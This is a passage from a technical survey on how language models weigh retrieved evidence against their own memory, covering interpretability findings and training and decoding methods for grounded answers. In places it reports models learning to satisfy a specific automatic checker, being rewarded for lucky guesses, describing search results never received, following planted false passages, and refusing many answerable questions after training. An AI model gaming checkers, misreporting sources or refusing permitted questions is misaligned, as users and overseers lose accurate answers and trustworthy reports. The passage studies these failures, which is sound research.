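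The model adopted the altered value less often the further it was from the model's own answer. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted the passage's figure when that was 30 mg or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg.

Models also followed a passage less often when their memory of the answer was stronger. Wu and colleagues measured that strength by the probability a model assigned to its answer without a passage. For every 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the model followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

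### Newer models and the effect of instructions

Recent models almost always follow a single false statement. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 questions. In another version, the model first answered from memory, then received the false sentence in the next turn. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also specified which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

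| Model | False sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The first column partly reflects ignorance, since the models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory. But even when the message also reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it gave the false answer to 98% of the questions it had originally got right. A model may also treat a bare sentence placed before a question as a premise to accept, which is often a reasonable reading.

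The strength of a model's memory had a clearer effect once the model had given an answer. Claude then followed the false sentence on 95% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, but on 72% of those about the most viewed.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match the evidence when a fact changes over time or is disputed, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. If so, evidence changes answers least often on some of the questions that need it most. Jeripity Venkata found no such pattern when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

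Instructions had the largest effect in these tests, but they don't always work as well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory while its input contained a full passage. Its answers matched its memory 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly (for instance, by blaming the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos on a dance party), and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory.

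Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models answered from memory more often on average, and in 17 of the 31 models memory was clearly stronger for countries that people write about more. But changing only the form of the question shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of answering from memory by 95 percentage points. Putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one model's use of the statement from 29% to 93%, while similar filler lowered it in other models. A single figure for how often a model follows the evidence it is given is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt used to measure it.

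### Copying and recall inside the model

Some researchers have looked inside models for the point where the two sources meet. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to a running list of numbers, or vector, that represents the token:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, including the evidence. The feed-forward update works on one token's vector at a time, and researchers commonly treat the feed-forward networks as the main store of learned facts.

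*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used this division to study why models contradict or go beyond correct evidence. For each attention head (one of the units that produce the attention update), the researchers measured how similar the answer was to the input text the head drew on. For each feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the prediction of the next token. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads scored lower on average in unsupported answers than in supported ones, while the feed-forward networks in later layers scored higher. The link between low head scores and unsupported answers was strongest in heads that specialise in copying. These heads had often picked up the right text, but the model lost that information in later processing.

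To test for cause and effect, they added noise to the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward networks. Both changes made supported answers less likely, with a much larger effect than the same changes to other components. They combined the two scores into a detector of unsupported answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.73 to 0.75 for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people have checked against their evidence.

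The detector's success owed a lot to the mix of tasks in that collection. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that its three tasks have very different error rates. When Llama 2 7B turned structured data into prose, 86% of its answers contained unsupported material, compared with about half in the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every answer from the data task and nothing else scored 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP. ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64 within single tasks and 0.52 on a different dataset.

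The comparison of heads used the same collection, so it may partly reflect differences between tasks. The interventions are better evidence, though they come from one small model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the detector also handles long inputs poorly, because its memory use grows with the square of input length, and that its feed-forward signal seems less informative for text that another model wrote.

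Later work also complicates the idea that recall causes these errors. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models write reports with numbered citations from up to 15 documents, and examined the feed-forward updates as the models wrote each number. They found larger updates for correct citations than for wrong ones, and suggest that memory can confirm what the model has read. The two results can both be true, since this study looked at citation numbers instead of whole answers, but a strong contribution from memory isn't always a sign of error.

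The components don't have fixed roles either. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" and "context heads" by their effect on each answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that memory and context signals overlap in the same heads. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, heads in that paper's experiments switched roles after a slight change in the conflict. Copying and recall probably rely on partly different mechanisms, but these studies don't yet give developers a dependable way to tell from a model's internals which one produced a particular answer.

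### Following or overriding the evidence

A model that always follows its evidence repeats every error in it, including planted false statements. If the model can override the evidence, it may go back to answering from memory, which grounding was supposed to prevent. The reader then gets an answer that the evidence doesn't support and can't tell whether the model corrected an error or guessed wrong.

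Simple odds show which source deserves more trust. Let p be the probability that the passage is right and m the probability that the model's memory is right, and assume that the two are independent. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the passage are

p(1 − m) : m(1 − p)

These odds favour the passage whenever p is greater than m. In the bridges example, the model's best guess is right 40% of the time. If pages about bridges are right 95% of the time, the odds are 0.57 to 0.02, or more than 28 to 1 in favour of the page. For the capital of France, m might be 0.999, which makes the odds about 53 to 1 in favour of memory, even though the page is just as reliable.

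The model has to estimate both probabilities, and the SimpleQA results show that models can misjudge m badly. Wu and colleagues tried a rule that chose between GPT-4o's answers with and without the passage by comparing its confidence in each. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but GPT-4o kept a wrong answer from memory about four times as often. Their questions also came with far more false passages than an ordinary search would return, which makes overriding the passage look more useful than it normally is.

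A model can resist false evidence without rejecting true evidence. In the ClashEval table, Claude Opus followed wrong passages about half as often as GPT-4o did and used correct ones just as often.

The right behaviour also depends on what the user wants. If the question is about the document itself, such as what a contract requires or what happens in a novel, the model should follow the document even where it is false. A model that grades answers against a reference should likewise follow the reference. Sun, Bai and Dredze describe a case where GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer reflected a passage that recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The answer did, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

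For questions about the world, an assistant should usually trust the evidence over its memory when the fact is recent, private or obscure, because its memory of such facts is weak or out of date. It should trust its memory when a page of unknown origin contradicts something well established, or contains an obvious slip such as a dose ten times too high. In that case, it should tell the user that the page disagrees, so that the user can check.

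When neither source is clearly better, the safest answer reports both. This is also difficult for models. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave GPT-5.2 pairs of conflicting passages and counted an answer as right only if it acknowledged both sides. The model scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when only one was.

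## Training models to stay within the evidence they are given

An instruction can make a model follow its evidence, but a small change in wording can undo the effect, so developers have tried to train models to do it consistently. WebGPT and GopherCite relied on paid raters for this training. Later methods mostly replace the raters with stronger models, automatic checkers or fixed rules. This makes training data much cheaper, but the judgment of what the evidence supports then depends on those substitutes.

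### Fine-tuning with documents in the input

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning on answers paired with their documents. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses it to prepare a model for questions about a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals. A typical training example contains a question, the document with the answer and four irrelevant documents. GPT-4 writes the target answer, quoting the relevant sentences and reasoning from them. One example question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The target answer quotes one sentence linking the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi.

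The irrelevant documents give the model practice at finding the right one. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, Llama 2 7B scored 35.3% after RAFT training. A copy fine-tuned only on questions and answers scored 6.4% when tested without documents and 4.4% when tested with them. On questions about Hugging Face's programming tools, documents lowered that copy's score from 61.1% to 42.6%, while the RAFT model scored 74.0%. Fine-tuning a model to answer from memory can evidently make it worse at using the documents it is given.

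RAFT also brings back part of the knowledge gap. In some training examples, such as a fifth of them, Zhang and colleagues leave out the document with the answer and keep only irrelevant ones, because they want the model to memorise the collection as well. The target answer appears to stay the same, which would train the model to quote a document it can't see. Leaving out some answer documents during training improved scores on some question sets, but every test question came with the right document, so the results don't show what the model does after a failed search.

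*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to label how well retrieved passages support what it writes. The training data starts as 150,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and a second model, the critic, adds labels to them. For each sentence of an answer, the critic decides whether a search would help. If so, software inserts retrieved passages, and the critic labels whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all. The critic also rates the usefulness of the whole answer from 1 to 5. The main model then learns to write both the answers and the labels.

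Unlike an ordinary demonstration, a "no support" label shows where the writer went beyond the evidence. The model may still learn to write the unsupported sentence, but it also learns to flag it. In use, it writes one candidate sentence for each retrieved passage, and software ranks the candidates by

score = p(sentence) + w₁ · p(relevant) + w₂ · p(fully supported) + w₃ · p(most useful)

where each p is a probability from the model itself. Developers can change the weights without retraining. Raising w₂ made the citations more accurate but lowered a measure of fluency, because longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more unsupported claims.

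Asai and colleagues tested the model on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. Citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to, was 66.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version. It was 5.0% for a model trained on the same answers without passages or labels, even though that model was given passages during the test.

GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of label, the critic learned to copy those labels, and the main model learned from the critic. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of label, so it presumably copied many of GPT-4's mistakes too. GPT-4's own knowledge could also affect its labels. If it has learned that a bridge opened in 1931, it might label a passage that says only "the early 1930s" as full support for that date, and the main model would learn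 to give an exact date when the passage is vague.

### Quotes before answers

GopherCite writes its answer and then picks a quote to go with it. Reversing the order gives

P(quotes, answer | question, c) = P(quotes | question, c) · P(answer | quotes, question, c)

where c is the retrieved text. The model now has its quotes in front of it when it writes the answer, as WebGPT did.

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces FRONT, a method for training models to stay within the evidence they are given. Each training example contains a question, five documents, and a target response that lists supporting quotes and then gives an answer with citations. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and a checker trained on human judgements removed the poorly supported ones, leaving nearly 8,000. ChatGPT extracted the quotes after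 writing the answers, whereas the trained model learns to produce the quotes first.

In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers that use the same quotes. The preferred answer comes from ChatGPT, and the rejected one, which fits the quotes less well, from a smaller model.

The table shows the effect of each stage on Llama 2 7B. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. The "facts covered" columns show how many of the expected facts the answers contained.

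| Training | ASQA: citation F1 | ASQA: facts covered | ELI5: citation F1 | ELI5: facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 17.6 | 24.3% | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| Answers with citations but no quotes | 65.6 | 40.3% | 41.2 | 9.6% |
| Quotes, then answers | 67.4 | 39.0% | 46.2 | 10.0% |
| Quotes, then answers, plus comparison of pairs | 73.6 | 40.8% | 56.9 | 9.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning on filtered answers. Writing quotes before the answer adds 2 to 5 points of citation F1, and training on comparisons between pairs of answers adds another 6 to 11, but neither makes the answers cover noticeably more facts. The results also don't show whether it matters that the quotes come first, because the model in the second row writes no quotes at all. A fairer test would train another model to write the same quotes after its answers.

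Citations were much worse when they were added to a finished answer. When ChatGPT answered from memory and software attached the most similar document to each statement, citation F1 on ELI5 was 14.6, compared with 48.2 when ChatGPT had the documents while writing. But the answers from memory covered 18.8% of the expected facts, compared with only 12.5% for those written with documents. On these questions, ChatGPT's memory seems to have held more of the expected facts than the search results did, so keeping to the evidence meant leaving some of those facts out.

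FRONT has no software to ensure that its quotes are exact. Human checkers found that 86% to 94% of them were genuine, depending on the question set.

### Letting a checker choose the examples

Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, need only four example answers with citations. Their method, CaLF, has the model produce the rest of its own training data:

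1. The model writes a variety of cited answers to a large set of questions.
2. An automatic checker tests whether the cited passages support each sentence, whether each citation is needed and whether the answer covers the expected facts.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on the answers that pass, then repeat the process until the pass rate stops rising.

Training also gives more weight to the words that matter most to the checker's verdict:

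loss = −(1/n) Σ w_t · log p(token t | question, passages, earlier tokens)

In a sentence naming Wright King as the actor who played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*, "Wright" and "King" have larger weights than "of" and "was". With this method, MistralOrca, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached a citation F1 of 81.5 on ASQA and 73.1 on ELI5. Fine-tuning on the four examples alone gave scores of 62.6 and 57.7.

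As with GopherCite, the model writes its own training answers, so it isn't learning to imitate someone who knows more than it does. A checker with only 355 million weights now determines whether the evidence supports an answer, and the checker's errors become part of the training data.

Aly and colleagues found signs that models learn to pass a particular checker. They tried four checkers in a simplified version of CaLF and measured citation F1 on ASQA. The highest score, 81.9, came from training with the same checker that did the final grading. Two checkers that had done better on a separate test of checking led to scores of 74.0 and 77.7. Results are therefore likely to be inflated when the same checker selects the training data and grades the trained model.

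Copying the retrieved passages is an even easier way to satisfy a checker. When Aly and colleagues submitted the passages themselves as the answer, citation recall and precision were both about 98%. The copies also covered more of the expected facts than CaLF's answers did, so they would probably pass all three of CaLF's tests. They did worse on other measures, with the score for similarity to the reference answers falling from 40.5 to 25.3 and the score for fluency falling from 80 to 12. CaLF may avoid this problem because it selects from answers the model already tends to write, and few of those are copied entirely.

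Staying within the evidence also makes answers less informative when the evidence is poor. On ELI5, where the search system was weak, human raters gave CaLF's answers 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.1 for the model fine-tuned on four examples, although CaLF's citations were better. On biographies, declining to answer when no retrieved page matched the person's name raised CaLF's factual precision from 83.4% to 88.9%.

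### Learning from pairs of answers

Fine-tuning shows a model what to write, while preference training also shows it what to avoid by pairing two answers to the same input, one that keeps to the evidence and one that doesn't. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. FRONT uses it in its second stage.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, build their pairs from altered facts. In one example, the passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The preferred answer is Željko Komšić, which follows the passage, and the rejected one is Charles III, which follows memory. Training then reduces

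loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model currently gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the model's probabilities from their original values.

As an invented example, suppose the model initially gives Komšić a probability of 0.2 and Charles III 0.6. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the ratios become 3 and 1/3. With β set to 1, σ is then 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11.

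The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. It would also be 0.11 if the probability of Komšić fell to 0.1 and that of Charles III fell to 0.033, with the remaining probability going to other answers. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to give the preferred answer.

The table shows how often four models followed a false passage on questions that needed only one fact.

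| Model | Before training | With a special prompt | After fine-tuning on preferred answers | After Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped. Bi and colleagues suggest that showing a model the wrong answer for comparison teaches it to follow the passage in general, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do.

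The advantage of pairs looks smaller in other results. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, tested Llama 3 8B on the same collection of altered passages. Its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 70.3% with fine-tuning and to 72.9% with Context-DPO. However, fine-tuning cut its accuracy on a set of ordinary retrieval questions from 44.8% to 21.0%, while Context-DPO lowered it by only one point. Both methods lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of following the passage. Pairs may therefore harm other abilities less, even where they aren't much better at teaching the model to follow the passage.

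Bi and colleagues write the altered facts themselves, so they know which answer matches the passage and don't need a judge to decide whether the passage supports an answer. This largely removes the knowledge gap for short facts taken from a database, but it wouldn't work for an explanation if it is a matter of judgement whether the passage supports it.

The drawback of this training is that every preferred answer about an altered fact is false in the real world. Qwen2 went from following 24% of false passages to following 74%, which makes it more faithful to its evidence but also easier to mislead. Bi and colleagues report that truthfulness hardly changed, but they measured it on TruthfulQA with no passage in the input, so a tendency to follow false passages couldn't lower the score. Adding training pairs that reward the model for rejecting obvious errors might help, though developers would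 have to decide which errors are obvious.

### Training models to refuse

Context-DPO always supplies a passage that contains an answer, so it can't teach a model what to do when no passage does. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, include refusals in their method, Trust-Align. Each of its 19,000 examples contains a question, a set of documents and two responses. If the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, the preferred response is a cited answer that GPT-4 assembled from reference claims. If the documents support none, the preferred response is a refusal.

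The rejected responses are real mistakes by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Song and colleagues collected about 41,000 faulty responses and kept the worst half, with some exceptions. These responses left out claims, answered when the documents were insufficient, refused when they were sufficient, or included citations that were unnecessary or didn't support the statement.

Without the refusals, Llama 3 8B answered every question on ASQA, even though the documents were insufficient for 36% of the questions. With the refusals, it answered 56%, and citation F1 rose from 81.4 to 88.3. But it also refused too often. The table compares the share of questions it could have answered with the share it did answer. The last column is based on the assumption that the model never answered a question it should have refused, so the true figures are probably higher.

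| Questions | Answerable from the documents | Answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 56% | at least 12% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 22% | at least 24% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 16% | at least 25% |
| ExpertQA | about 31% | 16% | at least 48% |

QAMPARI asks for lists of answers. ExpertQA was not part of the training data, and the model refused about half of its answerable questions or more. (The paper's scores for models that answered everything imply the 31%.)

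A model that refuses more questions does not always refuse the right ones. On ASQA, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered 89% of the answerable questions after this training. Judging by its overall answer rate, it also answered about 58% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 89% for a model trained with FRONT.

Preference training again accounted for less than half of the gain. Song and colleagues average their scores for refusals, correctness and citations. On ASQA, Llama 3 8B scored 56.7 with FRONT, 66.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on Trust-Align's data and 69.2 after DPO. The content of the examples seems to matter more than whether they are paired for preference training.

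If a document supports a good answer that the reference answer doesn't mention, Trust-Align labels the question unanswerable and trains the model to refuse it. The model can't see the reference, so nothing in its input explains the refusal. This may be one reason for the excessive refusals, though Song and colleagues didn't test it.

### Quoting from memory

All the methods so far put evidence in the input. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, instead train models to repeat text they memorised in pretraining. In their method, Quote-Tuning, the model writes several answers to a question from memory, and software measures how much of each one appears word for word in Wikipedia:

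quoting score = 25-character strings found in Wikipedia / all 25-character strings in the answer

Each DPO pair contains two answers of similar length, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Matching the lengths stops the model from learning simply to write more. Training raised Llama 2 7B's quoting score on Natural Questions from 34.9% to 54.5%, and the answers also came slightly closer to the reference answers. Before training, the model named LeBron James when asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in American basketball. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used phrases from Wikipedia about his six awards.

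The rule can be applied without a human or model judging support, but it doesn't measure whether the source supports the answer. Twenty-five characters is about four or five words, so a phrase such as "won the award a record six times" counts as a quotation whichever player's name comes before it. A model could raise its score by joining quoted fragments into a false sentence or by favouring stock phrases.

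Quote-Tuning also does not fill gaps in a model's knowledge. It can make a model draw on the more reliable parts of its memory, but a model that never learned when a bridge opened has no sentence about the date to recall. Readers still have to find the source themselves, although exact wording makes that easier.

### Rewarding the right answer or its support

With reinforcement learning, developers don't have to write a response for the model to imitate. Many recent systems use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and training makes a response more or less likely according to

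advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The result depends heavily on whether the reward is for a correct final answer or for support. Suppose that a bridge opened in 1931:

| Response | Reward for correctness | Reward for support |
|---|---|---|
| "1931", citing a page that gives that date | 1 | 1 |
| "1931", a lucky guess that cites an unrelated page | 1 | 0 |
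| "1934", citing a page with the wrong date | 0 | 1 |
| The bridge's length, copied from a page that gives it | 0 | 1 |
| "I couldn't find the date" | 0 | Nothing to score |

A reward for correctness gives a model the same credit for a correct guess as for a correct answer it read in the evidence. If the reward is for support instead, a useless answer can score as high as an informative one, provided it is well sourced.

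*Search-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to search while it reasons, as many times as it needs. Two models trained this way improved on earlier retrieval methods by 41% and 20% on average. *ReSearch* (2025) likewise uses a simple reward for the outcome and no demonstrations of reasoning. The model tries its own searches and learns from the ones that lead to right answers, which avoids WebGPT's problem with demonstrators' background knowledge.

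But rewarding correct answers brings the gap back when search fails. Suppose the model guesses the date of a bridge five times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.4, so training reinforces the two lucky guesses, which scored above it. Admitting failure would have earned no more than a wrong guess, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The reference answer now has the same effect as the demonstrator's hidden knowledge, because the model is rewarded for stating something it could not have known from its memory or its evidence. This fits what Chandradevan and colleagues saw in Search-R1, which almost never declined to answer and often described findings it had never received.

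Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, rewards a model for answers that are correct according to the passage it is given. The training set has 10,000 questions with passages that GPT-4o wrote from database facts. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of reasoning, some are mixed with unrelated passages, and some contain a false fact. A model that relies on memory loses the reward whenever the passage is false.

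Rewarding only short correct answers failed in their early experiments. The models tended to copy pieces of the passage and lost the ability to write full answers. So CANOE has the model write a long answer and then a short one, and adds up three rewards of 0 or 1:

- **Short answer:** 1 if it exactly matches the expected answer.
- **Long answer:** 1 if the model can still find the expected answer when the long answer replaces the passage.
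- **Format:** 1 if the parts appear in the required layout.

The second reward is clever because it needs no judge. If the long answer is "Super Mario originated from Japan", the model can work out the country from that sentence alone. But the reward checks only that the necessary fact is there, not that the passage supports the rest of the answer. An answer that also included an invented year and an invented home town for the designer would still earn the point.

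CANOE raised Llama 3 8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6%, and the trained models scored higher on average than GPT-4o. That comparison partly rewards models for following the passage they are given even when it is false, so a model that resists false statements loses points. On one set of questions, GPT-4o scored 79.6% with true passages and 42.7% with altered ones, where following the false passage counted as right. CANOE's training also includes false passages, so it carries the same risk as Context-DPO.

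### Rewards for long research reports

In 2026, developers have been applying these ideas to research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. A single correct answer is a poor measure of the quality of such work, so the newer methods break the work into smaller parts.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) does this for questions that take several steps. One such question might ask who designed the bridge that opened in the same year as a certain town's railway station. The method splits the question into statements about the station, the bridge and the designer. The agent earns credit for identifying the items the question doesn't name, for citing web pages that support each statement and for connecting the supported statements to the final answer. An agent that merely guessed the right designer would earn the full reward for correctness but fail the checks on evidence.

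For open-ended reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines four scores:

reward = 0.5 · criteria met + 0.2 · format + 0.2 · citation quality + 0.1 · use of search

A language model judges whether the report meets each criterion on a list prepared for the question. Under the reward's weights, a report that meets every criterion and has perfect format and search scores earns 0.8, even if its citations support none of its claims. A report with perfect citation, format and search scores that meets only half the criteria earns 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.75. If the judge gives credit for accurate material that the agent wrote from memory, training will favour the first report.

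A score for the finished report also doesn't show which searches were useful. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives each search credit only for the support it adds to each criterion beyond what earlier searches found, which discourages pointless searching. It combines this with a reward for the final report, since an agent could otherwise collect good evidence and then ignore it. Dr.Credit scored higher than the other open research agents in its comparison on all four sets of test questions, and seems to find evidence more efficiently when the number of searches is limited.

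These rewards remove the need for a demonstrator but make the judge more important. A judge that compares each claim with its cited page must read carefully but needs little outside knowledge. Deciding whether a report covers its subject well takes more knowledge, which can come only from the judge's own memory or from criteria someone prepared in advance. Like GopherCite's reward model, a judge that checks each citation separately misses evidence the report leaves out, such as a second page with a different date.

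## Methods applied while the answer is being generated

Developers can also intervene each time a model writes an answer, without changing its weights. The model gives each possible next token a score that determines its probability. GopherCite's software blocks misquotations by removing the scores of some tokens. Other methods raise or lower the scores, or change the internal activity that produces them, so that the evidence has more influence on the answer.

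### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which runs the model twice at every step, once with the evidence in its input and once without. The run without evidence shows what the model would write from memory. Software then combines the two scores for each token:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the evidence − a × score without it

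The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary generation. In terms of probabilities, the rule is

new probability ∝ p(token | evidence, question) × [p(token | evidence, question) / p(token | question)]^a

The ratio in brackets is large for tokens that the evidence made more likely.

Suppose a page says that a bridge opened in 1934, but the model remembers 1931. With the page in the input, 1934 scores 2.0 and 1931 scores 2.2, so memory narrowly wins. Without the page, the scores are 0 and 3.0. At a = 0.5, the adjusted scores are

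1934: 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0

1931: 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.8

Between these two answers, the probability of 1934 rises from 45% to 77%. At a = 1 it would be 93%.

Shi and colleagues report that LLaMA, when given text saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, still answered that it had won twice. They tested CAD on the altered passages from Longpre and colleagues' substitution experiment. At a = 1, the share of questions on which LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. With unaltered passages, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. CAD also made news summaries more consistent with the articles they summarised.

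CAD helped FLAN-T5 less, which Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version already followed 73.0% of the altered passages, and CAD raised this to 77.1%. On unaltered passages, CAD lowered its accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attributed this loss to FLAN-T5's training on those questions, but later studies found similar losses in other models.

### When the evidence agrees with memory

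CAD can turn a right answer into a wrong one when the model already knows the answer. Suppose the page gives 1928 as the year work on the bridge began and 1934 as the year it opened, and the model would correctly answer 1934 without the page. With the page, 1934 scores 5.0 and 1928 scores 3.0. Without it, the scores are 5.0 and −1.0. At a = 1, the adjusted scores are 5.0 for 1934 and 7.0 for 1928, so the model gives the wrong year. The score for 1934 was already high, so the page didn't raise it, but the mention of 1928 raised that year's score by 4.0.

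Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, reduce this problem by setting a separately for each token. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

a = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M)

P is the distribution with the evidence, Q is the one without it, and M is their average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no tokens. For the two bridge examples, it is about 0.18 and 0.05. The table shows the probability of the page's opening date, counting only the two years in each example.

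| Invented example | Ordinary | CAD, a = 0.5 | CAD, a = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page contradicts memory | 45% | 77% | 93% | 57% |
| Page agrees with memory | 88% | 50% | 12% | 86% |

AdaCAD avoids nearly all the harm in the second row, but it also loses much of the benefit in the first. Tests on Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used a set of altered passages and a second set in which they had inserted the model's answers from memory.

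| Method | Altered passages | Passages that match memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD, a = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

On these figures, CAD beats ordinary generation only if more than about 46% of passages contradict the model's memory, and AdaCAD only if more than about 14% do. When an assistant searches for well-known facts, the share may be below 14%. Developers could choose a weaker setting for CAD, but when Wang and colleagues tuned the setting separately for each of five question sets, AdaCAD still scored 3.4 points higher on average with Llama 3 8B.

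Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, mostly switch between the two runs instead of mixing them. Their method, NWCAD, applies these rules at each token:

1. If the two distributions are close and the run without evidence clearly favours one token, use the scores without evidence.
2. Otherwise, if the run with evidence favours one token, use the scores with evidence.
3. If neither applies, mix the scores as CAD or one of its variants would.

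The model used the third rule for only 1–2% of tokens, and removing it made almost no difference in a small test. Choosing which run to trust therefore seems to matter more than the contrast between the runs.

NWCAD only sometimes protects against misleading passages. In one example, a passage about US–China relations mentioned a 1978 announcement. Given the passage, the model said that the two countries normalised relations in 1978, but with NWCAD it kept its correct remembered answer, 1 January 1979. However, on 100 questions with misleading passages of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B was right 50% of the time with no passage, 29% with the passage and 31% with the passage and NWCAD. When a passage strongly suggests a wrong answer, the two distributions differ too much for the first rule to apply.

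Other methods apply the contrast only where it matters. In "The bridge opened in 1934", for example, the conflict is almost entirely in the date. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, concentrate the adjustment on such tokens. They report that, on models with up to 70 billion weights, their method followed the evidence 3 to 13 percentage points more often than the best training-free alternative.

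### Gains and costs compared

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The scores in the table are averages out of 100, and an answer that follows an altered passage counts as correct. The last column compares the number of tokens each method processed, including the prompt, with the number for ordinary generation.

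| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| CAD with that instruction | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| NWCAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

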